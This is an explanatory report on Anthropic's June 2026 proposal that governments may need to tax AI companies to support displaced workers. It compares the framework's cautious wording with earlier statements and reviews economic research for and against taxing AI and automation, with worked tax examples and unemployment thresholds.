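# Anthropic's proposal to tax AI companies to support displaced workers

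## What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a policy framework on AI and jobs on 10 June 2026. On the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy on his personal website. Both contain the idea that governments may have to tax AI companies to support people who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic added that it was willing to pay its share.

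Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to found Anthropic in 2021. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that want to weigh social impact alongside profit. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*, put its valuation at $965 billion and reported that it had just filed confidentially for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public.

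A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer gets the work done another way, in this case with AI. AI models read and produce text and other data in small units called tokens, and AI companies usually bill customers by the token. A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, profits, revenue or tokens. An excise tax is a tax on the sale or use of a particular product, such as gasoline, and the seller owes it even in a year of losses. If an AI company sells $100 of services that cost it $120 to provide, a tax on profits collects nothing from that sale, while a 3% excise tax collects $3. A token tax is an excise tax on AI use, set either as a fixed amount per token or as a percentage of the tokens' sale price.

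### The argument in Amodei's essay

Taxes take up very little of Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which covers five areas of policy, from safety testing to geopolitics. The economic argument is in the second area.

The argument starts from an old trade-off. Governments want economic growth, but they also want to pay for public services and look after the least fortunate. Growth is fragile and hard to achieve, and higher taxes or deficits slow it, so reducing inequality means less growth. Amodei calls this premise "generally correct" but suspects that powerful AI will upset it. Systems that do most cognitive tasks far better than people would speed up science, technology and the running of businesses, and could help build still better systems, which would raise growth further.

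The same qualities would make AI a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier technology, and would make it spread faster. Very fast growth and heavy job loss would then arrive together, from the same cause, and the job loss might last. Amodei pictures the economy as a dial stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". In such an economy, a government no longer has to work to encourage growth. The old reason for limiting redistribution becomes much weaker, and the main problem is how to give everyone a share.

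Amodei hedges each step, writing of what he suspects or what it is reasonable to think, and he calls large and enduring job loss at most "a decent possibility". The word "enduring" matters because earlier machines destroyed jobs too, and employment recovered. Economists have standard explanations for this. When a technology makes something cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that demand for workers also rises, an effect related to the Jevons paradox. Even if a machine beats people at everything, it can make economic sense to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind, a principle called comparative advantage. Amodei replies in a footnote that AI may move too fast for these mechanisms to keep up. He refers readers to an essay he published in January 2026 for the reasoning, and the June essay gives no employment figures of its own.

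He also stresses that job loss of this kind is "undesirable and dangerous" and that people need purpose as well as money. He thinks policy cannot supply that purpose, but can slow the losses and provide for the people who suffer them while society works out the rest.

Amodei first wants governments to track AI job loss much more closely. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude, but governments hold kinds of data that no company has. He also proposes incentives to keep people employed, including tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, better systems for matching people to jobs, and wage insurance, which pays workers who take a lower-paid job some or all of the difference from their old salary. These measures cost money and make markets less efficient, but Amodei would readily accept that, partly because he expects AI's productivity gains to make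 up for it.

The remaining remedy is long-term income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", which Amodei proposes only if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. Here he mentions taxes, in one sentence, as a way to fund a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work or income test. The money could come from "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax".

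Amodei does not say which companies are relevant. They could be developers such as Anthropic, the cloud companies that run the models, the chipmakers, or every business that replaces staff with software, and taxing each group would be very different. The alternative in the same sentence is a capital gains tax, which is not a tax on AI companies but on the profit people make when they sell assets such as shares in any industry. Amodei then mentions universal capital accounts, which are investment accounts for every citizen, and adds that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity". That remark is probably a better guide to his thinking than the phrase about companies. He expects a much larger economy to supply the money and leaves the choice of tax for later.

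### The framework's wording on taxes

Anthropic's fourteen-page framework concerns US policy. Anthropic (2026) begins with a more cautious reading of the evidence than Amodei's: entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen weaker employment growth in recent years, and economists' models range from modest gains to a doubling of output while wages collapse. Because the company cannot tell which future is coming, it groups its policies by unemployment rate, with one set for about 5%, one for about 10% and one for rates above any historical peak.

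At the two milder levels, Anthropic recommends a good deal of public spending, including wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep and retrain their staff, longer unemployment insurance, and monthly payments for people whose unemployment benefits have run out. It proposes no new tax to fund these measures. It would draw on the wealth of AI companies only through capital accounts, which it would like to see funded partly with AI shares.

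New taxes appear on page 13, under the most severe scenario. Anthropic reasons that if unemployment jumps suddenly, the government can borrow to support people's incomes, as it does in any recession, but that lasting displacement in a growing economy requires a lasting source of money. The present tax system is poorly suited to providing one because it taxes labor much more heavily than capital. When income shifts from workers to owners, the government collects a shrinking share of a growing economy just as the cost of income support climbs. Anthropic credits this point to the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood and concludes, "We will need new revenue sources."

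On what those sources should be, the company commits itself to nothing. "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario," it writes, and it goes on to name some "candidate mechanisms that may become necessary". For raising money the candidates are:

- a higher capital gains tax;
- broad-based consumption taxes, which apply to spending of nearly every kind;
- levies on AI use in particular, with tokens, compute (the computing power that models run on) or revenue as the measure;
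- "digital dividends", payments that the government would fund by taxing the digital sector.

Of the taxes the page lists, only the levy on AI use applies specifically to the AI business. A capital gains tax would collect from investors of every sort, a consumption tax would apply to purchases unrelated to AI, and a tax on the digital sector would cover many firms that build no AI models. The page gives three possible ways to measure the levy on AI use, with no preference among them. A second list covers ways to distribute the money, including basic income and publicly owned investment funds.

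Anthropic writes that "we are ready and willing to pay our fair share" whatever the tax base, and that AI companies that earn transformative returns have an obligation to see that those returns are broadly shared. It gives no figure for that share. Companies have to pay the taxes they owe anyway, so a promise to support a tax bill, or at least not to fight one, would mean more, but Anthropic makes no such promise.

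Anthropic introduced the framework on a web page titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the same title as Amodei's essay. The page is slightly bolder than the essay. In it, Anthropic describes its recommended responses as ones "that we are willing to help fund", including some that private firms do not traditionally finance. The company does not say how much it would contribute or whether the funding would come through taxes, donations or some other means.

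### How the headlines differed from the text

Fortune ran an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026) under the headline *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*. The report is more careful than the headline. It quotes Amodei as writing that a basic income "could be financed" by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and it notes that US unemployment stood at 4.3%, below even the mildest of the framework's three levels. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) has a fair headline but a less careful opening sentence, which says Amodei "called on governments to tax AI companies". The article gives the condition, that AI must first cause widespread and permanent job loss, two paragraphs later.

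Anthropic said that if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, the government will need new revenue, that a levy on AI use is one possible source, and that Anthropic would pay its share. This is less definite than a tax proposal from a legislator or a think tank, because it doesn't include a rate, a chosen tax base, a date or a draft law. Amodei calls the document on jobs "a policy framework", whereas he describes the other document Anthropic released that day, on testing powerful AI models, as "a legislative proposal".

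### From a 3% levy to a list of candidates

Amodei had been more specific a year earlier. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said the answer would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". He then sketched a token tax, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Whenever an AI company earned money from the use of its model, perhaps 3% would go to the government, which would redistribute it "in some way". Amodei said this was obviously not in his economic interest but called it "a reasonable solution to the problem".

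Axios added that the levy could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as Amodei expected. At 3%, raising $1 trillion would require about $33 trillion of taxed revenue, whether in one year or over many, so the estimate assumes an enormous AI industry. Amodei did not say who would receive the money, but his suggestion did specify a rate, a base and when a company would owe the tax.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (14 October 2025) presents nine categories of policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy experts, and arranges them by how fast and how badly AI disrupts the economy. Several involve taxes. Korinek and Lockwood suggested studying taxes on token generation, robots and digital services, and in some circumstances on computing hardware. The paper also includes a value-added tax, a national consumption tax that every G7 country except the United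 States already has, and a low-rate tax on business wealth, contributed by the tax scholar David Gamage.

One of the ideas ties an AI tax to displaced workers more directly than anything in the later framework. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined an assistance program modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US scheme that offered retraining and other support to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. The new program would start at about $700 million a year. If it had to grow, the government could pay for that by taxing the AI-driven revenue of firms above some high market value.

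Anthropic said the nine proposals did not "necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions". Its own view was that token and compute taxes "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce the company's revenue and profitability.

In January 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in the essay he later cited in June. According to Fortune (2026), he called for progressive taxation, which takes a larger share from those who have more, and thought it could be general or target the outsize profits he expected AI companies to make. He warned billionaires that if they did not back a good version of such a tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Fortune pointed out that Anthropic and most similar companies were then losing money heavily, and that Anthropic had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. Until then a tax on its profits would have raised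 little or nothing, while a 3% levy on revenue, the base he had named in May, would have raised money from the first day.

By June 2026 Anthropic had a framework of its own, whereas the October ideas had come from other people. The company had previously said that certain taxes deserved study. It now said that the government will need new revenue in the worst scenario, and stated in writing that it would pay.

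The tax proposal was vaguer in June. It dropped the 3% rate and gave no other. The tax base had been revenue, and later tokens, compute and profits. In June it became "relevant companies" in the essay and an open list in the framework. Anthropic also moved the levy on AI use to a more severe scenario. In October, it had placed token and compute taxes among the ideas for a moderate scenario, with measurable wage declines and job losses for large portions of the workforce. In June, they appeared only in the scenario where unemployment passes its historical peaks, and the 10% scenario contained no new tax. The October ideas were never company policy, so the change did not break a promise.

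### The research fund and the fellowship

Anthropic attached $350 million to the framework, with $200 million for research and $150 million for a fellowship. The total is half of what Mittal and Manning's assistance program would cost in its first year.

The research money goes to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which grew out of a program Anthropic had started a year earlier. That program advertised awards of $10,000 to $50,000 each. For the new fund, Anthropic plans grants mainly of $5 million to $30 million and will directly fund nothing below $1 million, according to *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which it published on 22 July with a call for proposals. At that size, $200 million pays for about seven to forty projects. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits that have run large field experiments can apply.

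Most of the agenda concerns workplaces, retraining, income support and public services. Some of the pilots it invites, such as guaranteed jobs, would provide income to displaced workers. The agenda discusses taxes under the heading of giving workers a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic concedes that evidence is lacking on who would bear the cost of taxes on AI returns, and on how different designs would affect revenue and the speed at which businesses adopt AI. It invites studies that compare corporate profits, capital gains, compute and automation as tax bases. Anthropic was not ready to choose a tax in June, and paying for this comparison is the most practical step it has taken towards choosing one.

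The fund has no public results yet. In June, Anthropic promised news "soon" of a first pilot program. On 24 November 2026, the fund's page, *Economic Futures*, set out the research priorities but named no grants.

The fellowship, Claude Corps, has moved faster. It will pay 1,000 people to spend a year helping nonprofits use Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* describes full-time jobs with a salary of $85,000 plus benefits and at least 400 host organizations, including a Texas food bank and a marine conservation group in Florida. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students, employs the fellows, and another nonprofit, Social Finance, measures the results. Salaries alone come to $85 million of the $150 million. Gamboa reported that each host also receives a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits.

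Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows* gives 19 October 2026 as the start date for the first group of about 100 people, with 300 more to follow in March 2027 and 600 in August 2027. In late November 2026, CodePath's *Claude Corps* was accepting applications for the August group until 31 January 2027. The same page requires host organizations to be customers of Anthropic's plans for nonprofits.

The program is for people at the start of their careers, such as recent graduates and those leaving military service. This fits the framework's evidence that AI has so far affected entry-level workers in exposed occupations. The program offers little to a bookkeeper or programmer who loses a job mid-career.

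## The economic arguments for and against a tax on AI

Anthropic's framework gives one economic reason for new taxes: the government will lose revenue as income moves from workers to owners. Economists have developed two others. The tax code may already push employers to replace people with machines, and employers may automate too fast because other people bear part of the cost.

### Lost revenue

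Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $80,000 a year with an AI service that does the same job for $20,000. Federal payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, takes 15.3% of wages at this level, half from the employer and half from the worker. Income tax takes roughly another 10% on average from people outside the top 5% of earners, according to *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). Including its half of the payroll tax, the employer was spending $86,120 a year on the worker. Switching to the AI service raises its taxable profit by $66,120, and the federal corporate tax takes 21% of that.

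| Federal tax per year | Worker at $80,000 | AI service at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | $12,240 | $0 |
| Worker's income tax | $8,000 | $0 |
| Corporate tax on the employer's saving | $0 | $13,885 |
| Total | $20,240 | $13,885 |

The government loses $6,355 a year. The 3% levy that Amodei sketched in May 2025 would recover $600 of this. Recovering the full loss would take a levy of about 32% on the price of the AI service.

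The table leaves out the tax shareholders pay on dividends and gains from selling shares. Acemoglu and colleagues put its long-run average at about 15%, after accounting for the many shares held in pension funds and other untaxed accounts. If the employer's remaining $52,235 of profit eventually reached shareholders and they paid that rate, the government would collect another $7,835 and end up slightly ahead. The government therefore roughly breaks even when the whole saving becomes taxable American profit.

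Employers often won't pay corporate tax on what they save by using AI. If competitors adopt the same AI service, they will cut prices, and the saving will go to customers. The employer's extra profit will then disappear, along with the corporate tax on it, although the government will recover some revenue when customers spend the money elsewhere. An employer that is losing money owes no corporate tax on the saving for the time being, and a multinational may book the profit abroad. The $20,000 fee for the AI service goes to an AI company that may also have no profit to tax.

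Even if total tax revenue doesn't fall, Social Security and Medicare lose $12,240 of dedicated funding, while corporate tax goes into the general budget. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that payroll taxes generally pay for programs that support workers, so AI would shrink the funding for these programs just when workers needed them. Congress could fix that without taxing AI by moving money from the general budget to those programs.

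Tax revenue depends most on whether the displaced worker finds another job and how much it pays. If she finds one at $60,000, she pays about $15,180 in payroll and income tax, and the government collects nearly $9,000 more than it did before the AI replaced her. At the same tax rates, a job at about $25,000 would make up the loss in the table. The true figure is somewhat higher because income tax takes a smaller share of low wages. The revenue argument therefore works only if many people stay out of work or take very large pay cuts. This is consistent with Anthropic's choice to reserve new taxes for its most severe scenario.

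### A tax code that favors machines

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether taxes encourage employers to automate work that people should still be doing. They calculated effective tax rates, meaning the share of the return on extra work or investment that goes to the government after deductions. The rate for labor was about 25.5%, or 33.5% including the public benefits people give up when they take a job. The rate for equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax law.

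More generous deductions explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s. Traditionally, a company that buys a machine deducts the cost from its taxable profit over the years in which the machine wears out. Under full expensing, it deducts the whole cost in the first year. The 2017 law allowed this for purchases from 2018 to 2022, and the 2025 tax law made it permanent.

Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) illustrate the bias with an example in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy. One business spends $500,000 on a machine over ten years, perhaps with a loan, and deducts the full amount in the first year. Another pays an employee $500,000 over ten years and has to spread the deduction over that period. They conclude that expensing "supercharges" the bias towards machines.

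The example is wrong about which part of the tax code is at fault. Both businesses eventually deduct $500,000, which saves each $105,000 in tax at a 21% rate. Employers can also deduct wages as soon as they pay them. A business that buys the machine with cash gets its deduction earlier because it pays earlier, so expensing treats the machine as the law already treats wages.

A loan changes this, but only because the interest is deductible. The borrower deducts the cost of the machine before paying for it, and if the interest weren't deductible, paying it would cancel out that benefit. At 5% interest, with equal repayments of the principal each year, interest on the $500,000 comes to $137,500, and deducting it saves the borrower about $29,000 in tax. Lenders pay tax on the interest they receive, at an average rate of about 17% by Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate. That returns about $23,000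 to the government, so the net subsidy is about $6,000.

Payroll tax on the $500,000 of wages is $76,500, which is by far the largest tax difference between the two businesses and is unrelated to expensing. If Congress returned to slower deductions, as Wamhoff and colleagues suggest it could, a business deducting the machine's cost over ten years would lose about $20,000 in today's money. This would offset part of the payroll tax by making machines more expensive. Cutting payroll tax would narrow the difference directly but reduce government revenue.

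Expensing is also less relevant to AI than to robots. A company that subscribes to an AI service owns no machine and deducts the fee as it pays, just as it deducts wages. The benefit of expensing goes to whoever owns the servers and reaches the subscriber only if it lowers the price of the service.

Anthropic's revenue argument relies on the gap between effective tax rates on labor and capital, but the 5% rate describes an investment that only just pays for itself. Expensing in effect makes the government a partner that covers 21% of an investment's cost and takes 21% of the proceeds. The government only recovers what it put in if the investment barely breaks even, but it collects 21% of the surplus if the investment earns far more than it cost. If AI companies make the outsize profits that Amodei expects and report them in the United States, the existing corporate tax will capture much more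 of them than a 5% rate suggests.

Acemoglu and colleagues also calculated the best tax rates in their model, which are about 18% on labor and 27% on capital, close to the reverse of the actual system. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4%, reduce the range of automated tasks, and make a special tax on automation unnecessary. If Congress leaves the other taxes as they are, the model supports an automation tax of about 10%, which would raise employment by 1.1%.

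The automation tax is meant to stop "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but saves employers little. When an employer saves 2% by installing a self-checkout machine, the employer and the economy gain almost nothing, but the cashier still loses a job. Preventing this keeps people in work and barely reduces output. A 10% tax would block only the uses that save less than about 10%. The AI service in the $80,000 example saves the employer more than three-quarters of the cost, so it would go ahead anyway. If AI turns out to be as good as its developers expect, so-so uses will cause little of the job loss.

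Two economists published comments with the paper. Eric Zwick objected to the assumption that savers respond to taxes about as much as workers do. He cited research that found much larger responses for capital, which would make the best tax on it lower. He also noted that when faster tax deductions led companies to buy more equipment, their total wage bill tended to rise, while employment held steady or rose. One study, however, found that such companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Lawrence Katz doubted that a tax authority could tell which investments replace workers. Two programs in the same category of software may have opposite effects on workers, and companies would relabel their purchases to get the lower rate.

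### Costs that employers do not bear

Even with a neutral tax code, an employer's decision to automate can harm people who have no say in it, but that harm alone doesn't justify a tax. A new restaurant harms the old one across the street, yet economists don't usually want to tax the new one, because customers gain more than the old restaurant loses. Someone arguing for a tax has to show either that the market leaves people as a whole worse off than they could be, or that the losers have no other source of help.

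In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that firms automate too quickly when displaced workers cannot easily borrow. A worker whose occupation is automated may need years to retrain and find a new one. Her income drops now and partly recovers later, but banks rarely lend to the unemployed against future pay, so a dollar this year is worth far more to her than a dollar in ten years. Her employer can borrow easily and compares present and future dollars at the market interest rate, so it will automate for later profits even when that takes income from workers when they most need it. Slower automation would reduce workers' losses in the years when they cannot borrow, and part of the profit would just come later.

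Beraja and Zorzi fitted a model to the wages of American workers in routine jobs since 1980. In their model, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, instead of 16. The overall gain is small, at 0.20% of consumption, or $120 a year for a household that spends $60,000. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and future generations lose 0.08%. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) reported an overall gain of 4%, twenty times as large, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on how the model is built.

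Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, arrive at similar rates for a different reason. In their model, fairness justifies the tax, because the workers who lose were no different from anyone else until the technology reached their occupation. People leave declining occupations slowly, at a rate of 2.7% a year for routine jobs in the United States. Incomes in those jobs fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until about 2025 to recover. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a tax of 7.5% to 10% on automation from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterwards, would have erased the affected workers' losses.

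They also distinguish taxing a technology from slowing its invention. A modest tax discourages only the uses that were barely worthwhile, so it reduces output only slightly, and it raises revenue for the government. Slower invention makes the technology worse for every user and raises no revenue. In their estimates, slower technological progress would have brought no benefit, even without a tax. Accepting their case for a temporary tax is therefore compatible with rejecting a pause in AI development.

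Anthropic cites both papers in its framework to support tax credits for companies that keep and retrain their workers, not a tax on automation. It recommends the credits at about 5% unemployment. Like a tax on automation, they would make replacing people less attractive, but the government would pay for them, whereas the tax would collect money from companies that automate and, indirectly, from their AI suppliers.

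In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) look at which technologies get built as well as how fast they spread. In their model, which they set out in an earlier draft (2021), a government that can move money between people at no cost should let companies choose whatever technology produces the most, and then share out the proceeds. A government that cannot do this should tax technologies that reduce the earnings of people who need money more than average, and subsidize technologies that raise those earnings. The tax rises with the size of the earnings loss and with how badly the people who lose earnings need the money.

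The 2026 version adds that steering becomes more worthwhile as machines make labor less valuable, but only up to a critical point. Past that point, there is less and less to gain from protecting wages that are worth little, so the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Anthropic, which also cites this paper, says that with unemployment near 10% it would support regulations and incentives that manage the pace of displacement, as long as they apply to every company.

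*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which the problem comes from consumer spending. Workers are also customers, so when one firm lays people off, every firm in the sector loses sales. The firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

In their example, workers spend half their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost pay. Replacing an $80,000 worker leaves $56,000 of pay unreplaced, which removes $28,000 of spending from the sector. If the sector has ten equal firms, the one that automates loses $2,800 of sales and its rivals lose $25,200. If the AI service costs $20,000, the firm weighs $60,000 of savings against its own $2,800 loss, although the sector as a whole loses $28,000 of sales.

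In the model, each additional task is harder to automate than the last, which determines where firms stop. If s is the saving per job, ℓ the lost spending, N the number of firms and k how steeply the difficulty rises, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. Their joint profits would be highest at (s − ℓ)/k. With the numbers above, firms automate about 1.8 times as much as would be best for the group. They all know this, but a firm that holds back alone loses the saving and still suffers from its rivals' layoffs. The remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the harm done to the other firms, here $25,200.

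In this model, neither a universal basic income nor a tax on capital income changes how much firms automate, because neither changes what a firm saves by replacing one more worker. Both policies are close to ideas in Amodei's essay, and they may still be good ways to support people.

A tax of $25,200 on a $20,000 service is far above the 5–10% in the other papers, and the assumptions behind it are much stronger. In the basic version, owners spend none of their extra profit in the sector, wages never adjust and output stays fixed. Weaker demand therefore lowers prices, which helps customers, but the model measures workers' welfare by their income, not by what it buys. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions in extensions of the model, and the problem never disappears. Flexible wages only raise the point at which it begins. If AI also increases output, the problem gets worse, because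 each firm automates more to win customers from rivals who are doing the same. The model also leaves out central banks, which can cut interest rates when spending is too weak. The model is better evidence that such a trap is possible than that a tax should be this high.

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude that governments should subsidize AI at first and tax it later. While people in cognitive jobs earn more than manual workers, AI that competes with them narrows the gap, which leaves the government less to redistribute. Once AI has pushed their pay so low that they start to consider manual jobs, more AI makes inequality worse, and the government should tax it. The paper proves that the best policy shifts from a subsidy toward a tax, but it gives no rates. They think the turning point could come soon.

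### The case against

The main theoretical objection to a tax on AI dates from 1971, when the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, even a government that needs revenue and cares about inequality should tax what people earn and buy rather than the inputs businesses use to make things. Taxing these inputs leads companies to produce in a more expensive way, which leaves less to share. Kellogg Insight's *How a "Robot Tax" Could Reduce Income Inequality* gives the examples of bricks for a house and robots in a car factory. AI that a company buys to do its accounts is also such an input.

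In the $80,000 example, the employer's saving of $66,120 a year would be enough to pay the former worker $50,000 for not working and still leave $16,120. If a tax leads the employer to keep the worker, that saving is lost. It would be better to let the employer switch and then tax the gain.

The result holds only if the government can set a suitable tax on every type of labor and every product, pure profits are either absent or can be taxed away, and markets otherwise work well. Most of the models that support a tax drop at least one of these conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that Congress has set the taxes on labor and capital badly and will not correct them. Beraja and Zorzi assume that workers cannot borrow enough. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the government cannot direct aid specifically to workers in declining occupations, and they say that such aid would be the better policy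 if it were possible.

Research that relaxes the conditions often supports only a low or temporary tax. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning studied a government that can tax income but cannot set different rates for different occupations. In that case, a tax on robots helps a little because it raises pay for the kinds of people robots hurt. They estimated that the best rate is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value.

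Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a robot tax is useful while some workers are still in routine jobs that they chose before robots arrived and cannot easily leave. Younger people can choose other work, so the best tax falls to zero once the older workers have retired. The three had expected to confirm that a robot tax does more harm than good.

The other objection is that a tax could hurt people who keep their jobs. AI can help a nurse, a programmer or a call-center worker get more done, which tends to raise pay. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* says that Acemoglu and colleagues overlook the useful things cashiers can do once self-checkout machines free them from the register. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) argued that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. Katz's comment makes the subtler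 point that driverless trucks could open new markets and create other jobs by making transport cheaper and faster, even though they might look like so-so automation that merely removes drivers. He also cites French evidence that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition, where companies that fail to automate may lose their business altogether.

Korinek accepts part of this objection. In an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, he contrasts driverless vehicles, which replace people, with assistants that guide less skilled workers through complex tasks. He favors lower taxes on labor and possibly taxes on technology that only replaces workers. A token tax charges the same for a million tokens whether they help a paralegal or replace one, so it fits the revenue argument better than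 the argument about harm.

### The assumptions that decide the matter

The case for a tax that slows automation depends heavily on how cheaply a government can help the people who lose from it. An older paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, explains that technological progress can always make everyone better off if redistribution costs little enough, but that compensating the losers may be impossible if it costs too much. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the government would have to spend about $20,000 per person on wage supplements to help the average automated worker as much as their tax does. The total would be orders of magnitude more than the United States has budgeted for workers displaced by trade. A government willing to spend that much has little need for a tax that slows automation, though it still has to raise the money. Otherwise, such a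 tax may be the only help that displaced workers get.

Whether displaced workers have other work to move to matters just as much. The temporary taxes in these papers give people time to change occupations, and the estimates come from automation that spread over decades. If AI displaces people much faster but new jobs eventually appear, the same logic probably supports a higher tax at the start, since more people would suffer a large fall in income at once. If new jobs do not appear, slowing automation does not help people change occupations, and the only reason left for a tax is to raise revenue. The tax should then raise as much as possible while discouraging as little AI use as possible, which favours taxes on profits or consumption over a levy on business use.

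The economists who want to slow automation would tax it early in the transition and let the tax fade, but Anthropic wouldn't levy AI use until unemployment is higher than it has ever been. By then, most of the chance to ease the transition would have passed, and the levy would have to be judged against other taxes purely as a way to raise money.

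## When the tax would begin

Anthropic's framework would introduce new taxes only once unemployment exceeds "historical peaks" and the government has to replace lost income for a large share of the workforce, possibly for years. At about 5% unemployment, the framework proposes capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for keeping staff. At about 10%, it proposes longer unemployment insurance and monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out. The ordinary budget would pay for nearly all of the measures at these two levels.

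At 10% unemployment, therefore, no AI tax would fund support for displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, at 170.7 million in October 2026. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million people would be out of work, 10 million more than in October 2026. The government would have to support them by borrowing, cutting other spending, or using existing taxes.

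At this level, Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement. These rules would have to apply to every company, because a firm that held back alone would lose its market to the others. The framework gives no example of such a rule. A levy on AI use would qualify, because it would apply to every company and make replacing people less attractive. It would also raise money. But Anthropic lists the levy only at the third level, and only as a source of revenue.

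### What counts as a historical peak

Anthropic does not say which peak it means. In the official monthly figures, which go back to 1948, unemployment was highest in April 2020, at 14.8%, after the pandemic closed much of the economy. It was back below 10% by August. During the Great Depression, the rate reached about 25% in 1933, according to an annual estimate that economists reconstructed later. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* uses the 1933 figure in its headline. In today's labor force, 14.8% would be about 25 million people, and 25% would be about 43 million.

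The third level could also begin at a lower rate. Average annual unemployment has never quite reached 10% since the Second World War, so by that measure the third level would begin where the second one does. The framework supports this reading where it describes unemployment "at levels never before sustained alongside an economy generating record output". A rate of 12% that lasted two years during a boom would fit that description, even though the rate in April 2020 was higher.

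In a scenario that the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published in September 2026, whether new taxes would begin depends on the choice of peak. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change, but gives no likelihood for any of them. Anthropic's framework cites Anton Korinek's work on taxes, and he is now an economist at the company.

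In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) by 2030. The economy grows by 15% a year. The labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, falls from 60% to 45%. Because the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without it (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

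This shift from labor to capital is why Anthropic says the government will need new revenue. But unemployment in the scenario is only 11.9%, below the April 2020 peak and less than half the 1933 rate, so the third level would not have begun on either reading.

Unemployment could go higher than the model suggests, since the model stops in 2030 and leaves out both advances in robotics and the risk that layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs. It could also be much lower, depending on how fast pay adjusts. If employers can cut pay quickly, they keep more people at lower wages. If they can't, they lay more people off. Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme scenario with four different speeds:

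| Time for pay to move halfway to its new level | Overall unemployment in 2030 | Cognitive workers' pay, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.1% | −42.2% |
| 1 year (main version) | 11.9% | −11.5% |
| 2.4 years | 13.9% | −2.9% |
| About 7 years | 15.2% | +2.8% |

If pay is fully flexible, unemployment is lower than it is today, but cognitive workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. A tax triggered by high unemployment would never start in that case. If pay is very rigid, unemployment rises just above its April 2020 peak.

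### How the government measures unemployment

Each month the Census Bureau surveys about 60,000 households for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, usually asking about the week that contains the 12th. The bureau counts people as employed if they did any paid work that week. It counts them as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and had actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks. People who expect their employer to recall them from a layoff don't have to be looking. Nearly everyone else is outside the labor force. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people, whether or not they receive benefits, divided by the labor force.

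Suppose 100 people are in the labor force and 4 of them are unemployed. AI then displaces 6 workers, and 4 of those 6 stop looking for work. There are now 6 unemployed people in a labor force of 96, so the unemployment rate is 6.25%. If all 6 had kept looking, it would be 10%.

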